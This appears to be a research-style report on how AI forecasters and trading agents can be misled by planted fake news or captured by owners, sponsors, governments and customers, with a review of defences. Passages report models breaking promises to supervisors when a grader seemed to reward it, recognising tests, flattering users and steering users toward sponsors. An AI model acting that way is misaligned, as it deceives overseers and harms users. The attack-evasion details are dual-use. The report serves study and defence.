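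Those tests labelled the fake text as adversarial, which probably made them too easy. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the fake text carried such a label, but changed it 46% of the time when the same text looked like an ordinary headline. Three newer models, including a version of GPT-5.6, sold their entire holding after one fake headline. They did the same after reading the fake press release that cut the value of Emulex, a US technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Human investors believed that release too, so AI forecasters may not be unusually easy to fool.

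Other attacks on trading systems have had smaller effects. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment, AutoRedTrader, that rewrote fake news in response to the trading agent's reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade. In another experiment, using look-alike letters and hidden text to alter one day's headlines cut annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points.

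An attacker who uses fake news to change an AI agent's trades won't necessarily profit. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of repeated fake good news about six stocks, and an agent with $10,000 ended up $1,309 better off on average because the shares happened to rise. To make money, the attacker would have needed to own the shares or trade ahead of the agent, whereas someone who wants a loan or a permit needs only the forecast to change.

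No evidence yet shows that newer models have solved the problem. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, GPT-5.6 switched sides on 87% of opposing stock forecasts, compared with 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 97% for Grok 4.20. More capable models than these were already available when the experiment appeared in November 2026. They may be harder to mislead, but even a better model can't determine from the text alone whether an unfamiliar event took place.

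## Can an AI forecaster be bent by its owner, its customers or a government?

The company that runs an AI forecaster can rewrite its standing instructions in minutes or change its training, so it doesn't need to plant fake news for the forecaster to find. Other people have to work through the company or its product. An advertiser can pay the company, a government can threaten its contract, and a customer can keep asking the forecaster until it gives a convenient number. These are all forms of capture, which is how people usually corrupted ratings and official statistics. Sponsors' instructions and users' opinions clearly change what AI models write, but the documented cases involve political statements and shopping advice rather than forecasts that anyone relied on.

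### Owners and employees

Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. Grok then kept bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, called this an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process, and xAI didn't say who made it, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions from then on.

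An earlier change, in February 2025, made Grok briefly ignore sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee for it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In July 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that Grok had been given new instructions to assume some media information was biased, and users accused it of leaning further to the right.

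These cases show that one person with access can change the answers a widely used chatbot gives all its users. People noticed the May change because it was clumsy. An instruction to take 3 percentage points off the chance of bankruptcy for certain companies would produce no odd sentences for users to share. The February change is a more worrying precedent for forecasting because it hid evidence instead of dictating an answer. A system without access to the critical articles can reason carefully and still give the forecast its owner wants. Publishing the system's instructions would expose an instruction like that, but not a bias that came from training.

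### Advertisers and sponsors

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for US adults on its free and cheapest plans. Its business plans have no ads. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it labels ads and keeps them visually separate. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*, reports in December 2025 had suggested that OpenAI's models might favour sponsored content. Anthropic has chosen to keep ads out of conversations with its Claude models. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether voluntary safeguards will last once advertising becomes central to OpenAI's business.

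So far, buying an ad in an AI assistant doesn't seem to get a company into the answer. KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026) reports that 88% of advertisers were not cited as sources in the answer beside their ad. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since the other 12% might have earned their citations or paid for them. A better test would compare answers to the same question before and after a company starts advertising.

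Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models behave when the business deploying them wants to promote its sponsors. They told 23 models that they were working for a travel site with sponsorship deals, then had a user ask about flights. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. According to a summary by Goodie, a marketing firm, 18 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%, so developers evidently have some control over this behaviour.

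*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten open models, which recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1%. The table helps because it shows the user both prices, but someone who asks for a company's chance of bankruptcy has no true figure to compare with the answer. In another test, models had instructions to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now old models, promoted the lenders in all 200 trials.

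A model may favour an advertiser without being told to. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of answers choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. Labelling an ad on the screen therefore protects the user only if the company keeps the ad out of the model's input. OpenAI says it doesn't show ads near health topics.

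### Governments as buyers and regulators

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order restricting which language models federal agencies can buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) says its purpose is to get reliable outputs, and that ideological biases or social agendas built into models can make outputs less accurate. It requires "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality". If an agency cancels a contract because the seller broke these terms and didn't fix the problem, the seller pays for the model's removal.

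The neutrality rule bans developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into their models unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. But the order's only example of an ideology to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion. Trump said at the time that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A company that wants federal contracts could reasonably guess which answers would bring complaints.

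The rules could also help expose capture. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) lets agencies ask sellers for a model's standing instructions and for any changes the sellers made to comply with another government's regulations. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the rules. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the rules to them. It expires after two years unless the office extends it.

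China regulates what AI services may tell the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require these services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. The stated purposes are to promote the technology's healthy development and to protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. The measures also direct providers to make their output more accurate and reliable. These requirements can conflict, because a censor might want an accurate forecast of unrest removed. The provider could then refuse to answer, which users would notice, or alter the number, which they probably wouldn't.

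We can only guess whether either government's rules have changed an actual forecast. But forecasts are easy to attack because nobody can prove at the time that one is honest. Suppose a US agency's AI forecaster gives a 70% chance that a new tariff will push inflation above 4%. An official who dislikes that answer can report it as ideological, and the company can't use the outcome to refute the charge because it isn't known yet. The company might find it easier to make its next model's tariff forecasts more favorable.

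### Customers who shop for an answer

A company can shop around for an AI forecast as it might for a credit rating, but far more cheaply. Suppose an honest forecast of its chance of bankruptcy averages 12%, but individual runs typically vary by 3 points. The lowest of ten runs will be about 7.4% on average. At $8 a run, lowering the forecast by almost 5 points costs the company $80. This works only if the company chooses which answer its lenders see. A lender can prevent this by running the forecaster itself or insisting on the average of all the runs.

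A customer can get more forecasts to choose from by rewording the question. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that models' forecasting ability depends partly on how the prompt frames the question. The simplest change is for the customer to tell the model what they already think.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measured the effect on probabilities. They asked models to predict how conversations would end and to judge whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. Each question came first with no opinion attached, then with an opinion attributed to a stranger identified only by a first name, then with the same opinion attributed to the user. The table applies their average results to a forecast that starts at 50%.

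| Model | After a stranger's opinion | After the user's own opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 49% | 76% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 57% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

The comparison with the stranger matters because an opinion can be evidence. For example, a supplier who thinks a company is in trouble may have seen it pay late. If the model knows nothing about the user or the stranger, the user's opinion is no better as evidence, so the extra movement in the last column is flattery. GPT-4o-mini shifted nearly as much for a stranger's opinion as for the user's, which suggests that a customer could get much the same result by writing "analysts believe". These are small or old models, and only one of the three tasks was forecasting.

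It isn't clear whether users sway a model more by claiming expertise. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average, and whether the user claimed to be a beginner or advanced made almost no difference. But *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models moved further when the source seemed more reliable.

### What training on approval teaches

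Models probably flatter users partly because users helped to train them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that flattered users and blamed the problem partly on giving too much weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) recounts.

Suppose a developer trains a forecaster on two signals. It loses the squared error of each forecast once the outcome is known, and gains a point whenever the reader gives a thumbs-up. Readers like good news a little, so each 10-point rise in the forecast chance of success makes a thumbs-up 0.6 percentage points more likely. If the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected reward is

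0.06*p* − (*p* − *q*)² + a constant

which is highest when *p* = *q* + 0.03. A preference too weak for most readers to notice in themselves is enough to make every forecast 3 points too hopeful. If the developer drops the first signal and trains on approval alone, nothing stops the forecast from rising until readers no longer believe it. Developers have a practical reason to rely on approval, because a rating arrives in seconds and the outcome may take years.

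Users can cause a similar problem by checking surprising answers more often than expected ones. In the theoretical model in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, an AI that aims to look reliable then does best by moving its answers towards what the user already thought. A manager who double-checks only bad news therefore rewards forecasts that contain less of it. If the user checks all answers equally often, the incentive reverses and the AI exaggerates, because bold answers look well informed.

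Further training may make a model better at working out what its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's answers during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which, for example, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference between the two copies' behaviour showed whose preference influenced the model more.

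The grader's influence grew over the training run, while the outcomes of conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
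|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on whether the grader seemed to reward it. This is strong evidence about o3 on these coding tasks, but the increase was smaller and less certain on some of the other coding tests. Nobody has run the experiment on a forecaster. If the result carries over, whoever decides how to grade a forecaster has the most powerful means of capturing it. Grading by outcomes would favour accuracy, but a ten-year forecast needed for training this year has to be graded by opinion, because its outcome isn't known yet.

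### How many questions reveal a 3-point tilt?

A small bias in a forecast can be worth a lot of money. In the earlier example, a shop chain owes 200 suppliers $100,000 each. Lowering its forecast chance of bankruptcy by 3 percentage points would save the chain $600,000 a year, and it could offer the forecaster's owner a good share of that.

The usual accuracy scores won't reveal a tilt, because they don't measure the direction of errors. *OptimismBench* (2026) points out that the same calibration score can come from a model that is always too optimistic, always too pessimistic or neither. An auditor has to keep the sign of each error, by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast, and then average the results. An honest, well-calibrated forecaster should average about zero, and one that always adds 3 percentage points should average about 0.03.

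The difficulty is that single outcomes are so noisy. If events have a true chance *q*, the typical spread of an outcome is *s* = √(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 0.5 for an even chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a tilt *d*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs about

*n* = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

resolved questions. For a 3-point tilt on even-chance questions, that is (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.03)², or about 2,200.

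| True chance of the events | 10-point tilt | 3-point tilt | 1-point tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 2,200 | 19,600 |
| 20% | 125 | 1,400 | 12,500 |
| 10% | 70 | 780 | 7,100 |

Metaculus had 99 questions for its spring 2026 comparison. With that many questions, each equally likely to resolve yes or no, an auditor could reliably detect a tilt in the forecasts only if it were about 14 percentage points or more.

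Even these numbers are too optimistic, because they assume that outcomes are independent, whereas a recession bankrupts many companies at once. If the outcomes of even-chance questions have a pairwise correlation of just 0.01, the average error will typically be off by 5 percentage points, however many questions the auditor collects from the same period. The model also has to stay the same while the outcomes come in. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, whereas Wu and colleagues' results implied about 71%. Maier's team suspects that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. An owner with something to gain would also bias only the forecasts that matter to it, so thousands of other resolved questions wouldn't help the auditor detect the bias.

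Comparing two companies' forecasters on the same questions is much faster, because nobody has to wait for outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that AI models' forecasting errors are correlated. This makes a second model a poor check on the first one's unintentional errors, but it also makes a tilt in only one of them easier to see. If the gap between two forecasters typically varies by 10 points from question to question, about 87 questions would reveal a 3-point tilt.

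One model may simply be more optimistic than the other, so the auditor also needs questions in which neither company has a stake. If the gap between the models appears only where one company stands to gain, optimism is a poor explanation. The comparison takes about 175 questions of each kind. The questions should look like ordinary customers' requests, since Højmark and colleagues give examples of models recognising a test and choosing the answer they expected to be rewarded.

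The comparison fails if both forecasters are biased in the same direction. Two companies that sell to the same government, or train on the approval of similar customers, could each add 3 points to the same forecasts, and the gap between their forecasts would stay at zero.

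## Which defences have worked, and would they work for AI?

Consulting several forecasters instead of two helps if most are honest and the formula that combines their answers limits the damage a few liars can do.

### Averages that survive a few liars

Suppose ten analysts estimate a company's chance of bankruptcy. Their honest answers, in per cent, are 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16. The mean and the median (the average of the fifth and sixth answers) are both 12. A trimmed mean that drops the two lowest and two highest answers and averages the other six is also 12. The company then bribes the most pessimistic analysts to answer 0%.

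| Analysts bribed | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Two | 8.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| Three | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Five | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

With two liars, the trimmed mean and the median do about equally well. Neither gets back to 12, because the bribes also removed two high answers. A third liar hurts the trimmed mean more than the median, because the trimmed mean drops only two answers from each end. The median holds up best until half the analysts are lying, and then it does worst. The damage to the mean is limited here only because a probability can't go below zero. If the analysts were estimating a share price, one absurd answer could move the mean as far as the liar wanted.

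That favours the median against a few big lies, but many small lies can move the median at a lower cost than the mean. Suppose all ten analysts would honestly say 12% and the company wants 11%. If the cost of a lie is the square of its size in points, moving the mean costs at least 10, with every analyst taking off one point. Moving the median costs only 6, because six analysts taking off one point are enough. But if every lie costs the same, the mean is easier to move, since one analyst can do it by taking off ten points, while moving the median takes five liars. The trimmed mean falls in between in both cases, costing 8 to move in the first and requiring three liars in the second.

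*Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) proves a general version of this. The mean is hardest to manipulate when the manipulator's cost depends only on the size of each distortion, and the median is hardest when it depends only on the number of distortions. When the cost depends on both, a trimmed mean can be best, and more should be trimmed as the cost per distortion becomes more important.

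One fake web page can shift every AI forecast at once, and taking the median doesn't correct for that. If the page lowers each of ten forecasts by 3 points, the mean, the trimmed mean and the median all fall by 3 points. The median seems more useful when a page affects only a few of the forecasts, because it limits the effect of extreme values and an extreme claim costs about as much to publish as a mild one.

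### How much should each trade count?

*Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) looks for the best rule for weighting trades in a benchmark based on real trades. In their model, an administrator sees the price and size of each trade but not what the trader stands to gain from the benchmark. A manipulator trades at a distorted price, loses money on that trade and hopes to gain more on other contracts. The administrator takes a weighted sum of the prices, with weights that depend only on trade size, and wants the result to be right on average and to have the smallest possible squared error.

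If the administrator can add up each trader's trades, very small totals should get almost no weight, because distorting tiny trades costs almost nothing. The weight should rise with the total and then level off, so that a few traders with huge totals don't dominate the benchmark.

Levelling off fails if traders can split their trades without detection. If the weight stops rising at $50 million, someone with $100 million to trade can make two $50 million trades and get twice the weight. Splitting makes no difference only if the weight *f* satisfies

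*f*(*s*₁ + *s*₂) = *f*(*s*₁) + *f*(*s*₂)

for trades of any sizes *s*₁ and *s*₂, which means that weight must be proportional to size. The best rule of this kind is therefore the volume-weighted average price, which many exchanges already use to settle futures.

Duffie and Dworczak find that the most accurate benchmark usually allows some manipulation, because the weights that would eliminate it discard too much useful information. They do not consider formulas, such as the median, that ignore unusual prices. The published version, *Robust benchmark design* (2021), adds a rule that resists one form of collusion between traders.

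Jarrow and Li (2022) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, where one large trader can hide trades behind ordinary market activity, volume weighting encourages manipulation and equal weighting discourages it. The better weighting seems to depend on whether the greater danger is one very large trader or many small trades with a single owner. Neither paper tests its answer on real manipulators.

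An AI forecaster has no obvious equivalent of trading volume. Splitting a $100 million trade in two doesn't increase the volume, but anyone can easily increase the number of web pages that make a claim by copying one. If a forecaster gives more weight to claims that more pages repeat, people can sway it by copying pages. It would do better to weight evidence by something hard to fake, such as an auditor's signature.

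### Paying people in Nairobi to fool an algorithm

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured how hard different kinds of evidence are to fake. Lenders in Kenya were scoring borrowers by how they used their phones, and borrowers were learning which habits raised their credit limits. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built a similar app that paid people according to what it predicted about them. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi.

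The app first recorded how people normally used their phones. Then, in randomly chosen weeks, it paid them to change one habit, for example by offering 3 shillings for each text they sent, up to 250 shillings. People found texts easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing calls and texts easier than incoming ones. They also found it easier to change the average length of their calls than how much the length varied. The researchers had held focus groups to find the best tricks and discussed them with participants, much as a company might hire hackers to test its security.

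The standard rule for guessing a trait uses the weights that work best on honest behaviour. The alternative rule chooses weights *β* to minimise the average of

(*y* − *β*₀ − *β* · (*x* + *C*⁻¹*β*))²

where *y* is the truth, such as a person's income, *x* is their honest behaviour, and *β*₀ is a constant. The term *C*⁻¹*β* is how much they change their behaviour in response to the weights, and it is larger for habits that are cheap to fake. Like the university that puts less weight on test scores to discourage gaming, the rule gives up some accuracy on honest data, but here the researchers had measured the costs of gaming.

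Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Showing people how the rule worked reduced predictive performance by 23% on average for the standard rule, but by only about 8% for the alternative.

This is good evidence that anticipating manipulation can help, though the rewards were small and the predictions weak. Even without gaming, a rule based on three phone habits explained less than 2% of the variation in income. The paper's later title, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), is a fairer description.

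In their simulation, the standard rule had a squared error of 0.27 when nobody gamed it and almost 4,000 when people did. The alternative had an error of 1.9 with gaming but 9.2 without it, so it would be a poor choice for forecasts that nobody wants to manipulate. When the researchers deliberately used the wrong costs, the alternative's error under gaming rose to 10.8. Retraining the standard rule on each new round of gamed data reduced its error to 626, then 8.4, and to 2.1 after 100 rounds, but a lender that learns this way could lose a lot of money in the early rounds.

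Nobody has yet built an AI forecaster this way. Building one would require estimates of how much it costs to fake an anonymous news story, a set of company accounts or a customs record, and those costs fall as AI gets better at forgery.

### Filtering what an AI forecaster reads

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences against the fake articles that reversed most opposing forecasts. The first was a filter in which the model checked each article separately before forecasting and discarded any it judged to be fake. This cut the share of opposing stock forecasts that switched sides from 74% to 23%, about the same as when the system never finds the fake.

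The filter removed 99.7% of the invented articles, but also 34% of the genuine ones and 47% of genuine breaking news. When there was no attack, it changed 27% of the decisions a user would have made, compared with 18% from just running the system again.

Zhang and Stadie then acted as an attacker who knew about the filter, changing one fact in each of a set of genuine articles. The filter caught only 35% of the edited articles, and the articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts whether the filter was on or off. That is still much better for the user than 74%, because an edited article is less persuasive than an invented disaster.

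Lu and Zhang tried simpler filters on small models. One discarded text that a language model could predict too easily, as is often the case with AI-written text. It removed every fake and only 5% of genuine news. When they made the fakes' wording more random, 69% got through and the attack reversed 67% of opposing forecasts. Another filter accepted only the 2,000 most common publishers. It blocked fakes from obscure websites without reducing accuracy, but the attack regained its full effect when they relabelled the same fakes with approved publishers' names.

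Digital signatures could prevent that kind of relabelling, though they can't show that a story is true. In 2015 somebody filed a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon on the SEC's own filing system, and the shares rose 20%.

### Keeping the readers apart

The second defence in Zhang and Stadie's experiment splits the news archive into eight parts, runs the forecaster once on each part and takes the median of the eight forecasts. One fake article can then affect only one forecast. Reversals fell to 14%, from 82% when every run read the fake.

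An attacker can respond by publishing several versions of the story, for example one about earnings and another about a rival company, so that copies end up in several parts. The table shows how often opposing forecasts switched sides when the attacker published several versions, edited genuine articles, or did both. About 9% switched when the undefended system ran eight forecasts twice with no fake.

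| Fake articles in the archive | Separate parts only | Separate parts and filter |
|---|---|---|
| One invented | 15% | 11% |
| Four versions of an invented story | 38% | 11% |
| Four versions of an edited genuine article | 17% | 7% |
| Sixteen versions of an edited genuine article | 26% | 18% |

The two defences work well together because each stops an attack that the other can miss. The filter catches invented stories however many copies there are, and an edited article doesn't affect the median unless copies of it reach about half the parts. Sixteen edited copies begin to overcome both defences, and no one has tested more than that. The last row covers only 42 questions, so its figures are rough.

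The defence takes 48 calls to an AI model per forecast instead of one. It also raises the share of forecasts too close to zero to act on from 62% to 76%, and the filter discards 39% of the genuine passages. Dividing up the archive requires control of it. A company with its own news database can do this, but a forecaster that searches the open web can use only the filter.

Lu and Zhang found a version that needs less computation. Their small model made one forecast from each article it kept, plus one without any article, and took the median. This also improved accuracy on clean news, reducing the average squared error from 0.250 to 0.222. One fake article had almost no effect, but five reversed 52% of the forecasts that disagreed with them, because they often made up most of the articles the model had kept.

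Tracing a forecast to its sources could help when the archive can't be divided. Zhang and Stadie suggest identifying which article decided a forecast and giving less weight to events that only one source reports. Near-identical articles would count as one source, so an attacker couldn't get around the rule by publishing copies. Zhang and Stadie haven't tested the proposal. A forecaster that followed the rule would also be slow to react to genuine scoops, which are often the most valuable news.

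These results strongly support adversarial testing, in which the testers know the defence and try to beat it. Each defence looked close to a solution against the original fake articles, but a new prompt was enough to get around it. A change can also improve a forecaster's results on ordinary tests while making it easier to manipulate. Lu and Zhang told a forecaster to be more sceptical and to keep only the most relevant articles. Its squared error fell from 0.250 to 0.184, but five fake articles reversed 77% of opposing forecasts instead of 74%. The fakes were highly relevant, so the stricter selection removed mostly genuine news.

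### Ten models, one bad page

Asking several companies' models is easier than dividing up the web. It reduces errors that differ between models, but not errors they share. If *N* equally good, unbiased models have errors with an average correlation of *r*, combining them leaves

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*

of one model's squared error. With ten independent models, 10% of the error remains. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the correlation at 0.77 for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. At that level, ten models would still have 79% of the error of one.

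Those were older models without web search, and part of the correlation is chance, because even two perfect forecasters miss in the same direction when something with a 10% chance happens. But newer or better models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more correlated errors, even when different companies had made them. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), models gave similar trading signals although each worked separately. Disease forecasting has the same problem. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) describes a combination of models that improved accuracy by 34%, but could have improved it by 97% if the models' errors had been independent and unbiased.

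Adding a model that forecasts differently can therefore help more than adding another accurate one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team included Grok 4, which was only the third most accurate model on its own. Replacing it lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the two made much the same forecasts. The sample is small and the differences have no error bars.

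All five models worked from research that the team had collected in advance, so the experiment can't show whether variety protects against a false page. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because models that search the same web can all find the same page. If five models each have a 20% chance of being misled, and they read different pages and go wrong independently, a majority will be wrong about 6% of the time. If instead they all find the same fake page 20% of the time, and it fools every model that reads it, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, as often as any single model.

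Real models seem closer to the second case. On prediction-market questions, each of the four models that Zhang and Stadie tested switched sides on 73% to 77% of opposing forecasts after reading the same kind of fake. Averaging agents' forecasts within the rebuilt version of Bridgewater's system didn't help much either, cutting the share of changed decisions only from 39% to 34%. Forecasts from five companies' models are independent only if the models also get their evidence from different sources.

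### Coherent answers and good scores

Some errors show up before anybody knows the outcome. A forecaster that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election must be wrong somewhere. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this into a test. They treat the forecasts as betting odds and calculate the profit somebody could guarantee by betting against them. If a model gives an event probability *p* and its opposite probability *q*, the profit is

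−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

which is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. The model fails if the profit reaches 0.01, as it does with probabilities of 50% and 60%.

Among 2024 models, those that did better on these checks also tended to forecast better. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's answers to satisfy some of the checks, the answers did no better on the other checks and were no more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models now handle logically related markets reliably. But in *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tested seven leading models, two were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average and three were persistently incoherent. Training on real outcomes may help. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which such training made forecasts more coherent, even though coherence wasn't a training goal.

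However, coherence is weak evidence of honesty. If a fake bankruptcy report misleads a model, its forecast of bankruptcy will rise and its forecast of survival will fall to match. The checks are more likely to catch an owner who alters answers to one question and forgets the related ones. Even then, a small change could go undetected. If an honest forecast of bankruptcy is 12% and the owner lowers it to 9% but leaves survival at 88%, the guaranteed profit is only about 0.002. To detect the change, an auditor would have to look for the same 3-point gap across many companies.

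Scoring forecasts on resolved questions compares them with what happened instead of with each other. This gives forecasters a reason to be accurate, but it is a slow and insensitive way to detect manipulation, since finding a 3-point tilt can take more than 2,000 questions. Scores are more useful for testing a defence in experiments where researchers know which articles are fake. On ForecastBench questions where the fake article pointed to the wrong answer, it reduced accuracy by 25 percentage points, and Zhang and Stadie's filter eliminated that loss.

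### Changing who pays and what a forecast can trigger

A filter can't stop the company that runs it from biasing the forecasts. The evidence on how to prevent capture comes from forecasters that predate AI, and the case for applying it to AI rests mostly on argument.

One defence is to prevent the subject of a forecast from choosing or paying the forecaster. Having investors pay for credit ratings seems to have helped only when those investors wanted accurate ratings. A regulator could collect fees from all the companies being forecast and assign each company an AI forecaster at random. Companies could then no longer pick the forecaster that gives the most favourable answer, but random assignment wouldn't help if every forecaster biased its answers in favour of the whole industry.

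Audits can find manipulation that accuracy scores miss, because a single hidden instruction in a log may be stronger evidence than thousands of forecast outcomes. The AI company would have to record each model version, its standing instructions and the pages it read, and an outsider would need the right to inspect those records. Logs wouldn't reveal a bias that came from training, so auditors would also need to test the model with their own questions. Fiscal councils have long provided outside checks on budget forecasts, but studies disagree about how much they improve the forecasts.

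Penalties work only if somebody can identify the culprit. They seem to have deterred LIBOR manipulation by banks, which are easy to identify, but a person who plants a fake article may be anonymous. Penalties can also fall on honest forecasters, as the case of Greece's chief statistician showed.

Limiting what one forecast can trigger reduces the reward for manipulating it, even if nobody detects the attack. Hernando-Veciana describes how a trader used $10 million to inflate the price at which Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform, valued a token as collateral. The trader borrowed more than $116 million against the token and defaulted. If the platform had allowed only $5 million a day in loans against it, the trader would have had to keep the price up for more than three weeks to borrow as much.

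Gradual responses help for the same reason. In the earlier example, pushing the forecast chance of a drug's approval from 42% to 37% triggered the sale of an entire shareholding. If the rule were to sell 2% of the holding for each point the forecast falls, the same push would trigger a sale of only 10%. The drawback is a slower reaction to real bad news. The best evidence for this approach is Polymarket's 60-second average, which made a last-moment push much less effective. Making some decisions at random can also weaken a manipulator's control, but people rarely keep a promise to take the worse option.

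### Should the method be secret?

Secrecy helps because people can game a rule more precisely when they know it. In Kenya, disclosing the standard rule reduced its performance by almost a quarter. Many companies therefore hide their formulas and change them from time to time. If a bank published exactly how its AI forecaster weighs evidence, fraudsters would know what to fake.

But Björkegren and colleagues argue that secrets leak, and that people can work out a rule from experience or learn it from others. Secrecy then favours people with the best contacts. It may also be illegal where people have a right to an explanation, as under European data protection law, which requires "meaningful information about the logic" of some automated decisions. Above all, secrecy protects the owner from scrutiny, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has changed a secret formula to improve it or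 to please a customer.

In the Kenyan experiment, Björkegren and colleagues estimate that moving from a secret rule to a public one would reduce performance by less than 8%. This suggests that a better rule can be made public with little loss. The loss could be much larger in a setting with professional attackers and bigger rewards.

For AI forecasters, secrecy seems to give little protection against the simplest attack. The fake articles in Zhang and Stadie's experiment worked even though the attacker knew only the question, not the model or how it searched. Knowing the defence mattered more, because the attacker needed it to choose between copying a story and editing a genuine one. But there are few defences, and each of these tricks took only one prompt, so an attacker could try them all. Public descriptions also let the researchers rebuild two leading forecasters and find weaknesses that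 their owners could then fix, though a criminal could have found them the same way.

In Choo and colleagues' experiment, suspicion led people to ignore good forecasts. This makes it harder to decide whether to keep a method secret or publish its weaknesses. Secrecy gives people no way to settle their doubts, but a list of weaknesses might alarm them even more. The experiment didn't compare the two.

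A forecaster could publish how it selects and weighs sources, let auditors see everything, and keep secret only which questions the auditors will check or exactly when it will take a reading. Each of these secrets loses its value once used, so a leak does limited damage, and people can still check the owner's work afterwards. Nobody has tested this arrangement on an AI forecaster.

### The defences compared

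In the table, "tested on AI" means researchers tried the defence, or measured the weakness it is meant to fix, on AI forecasters. "Tested elsewhere" means the evidence comes from markets, ratings, official statistics or the phone experiment. "Only argued" includes mathematical models and reasoning that nobody has checked against real or simulated attacks.

| Defence | Input manipulation | Capture | Outcome manipulation |
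|---|---|---|---|
| Median of forecasts from separate sources | Tested on AI: stops one fake, fails against several versions | Only argued: helps if most forecasters have different, honest owners | Only argued: no help if the event itself changes |
| Weighting by volume | Only argued: removes the gain from splitting trades | Only argued: no help | Only argued: makes a settlement price costlier to move |
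| Weights that anticipate gaming | Tested elsewhere: smaller loss when people know the rule | Only argued: no help, as the owner sets the weights | Only argued: no help |
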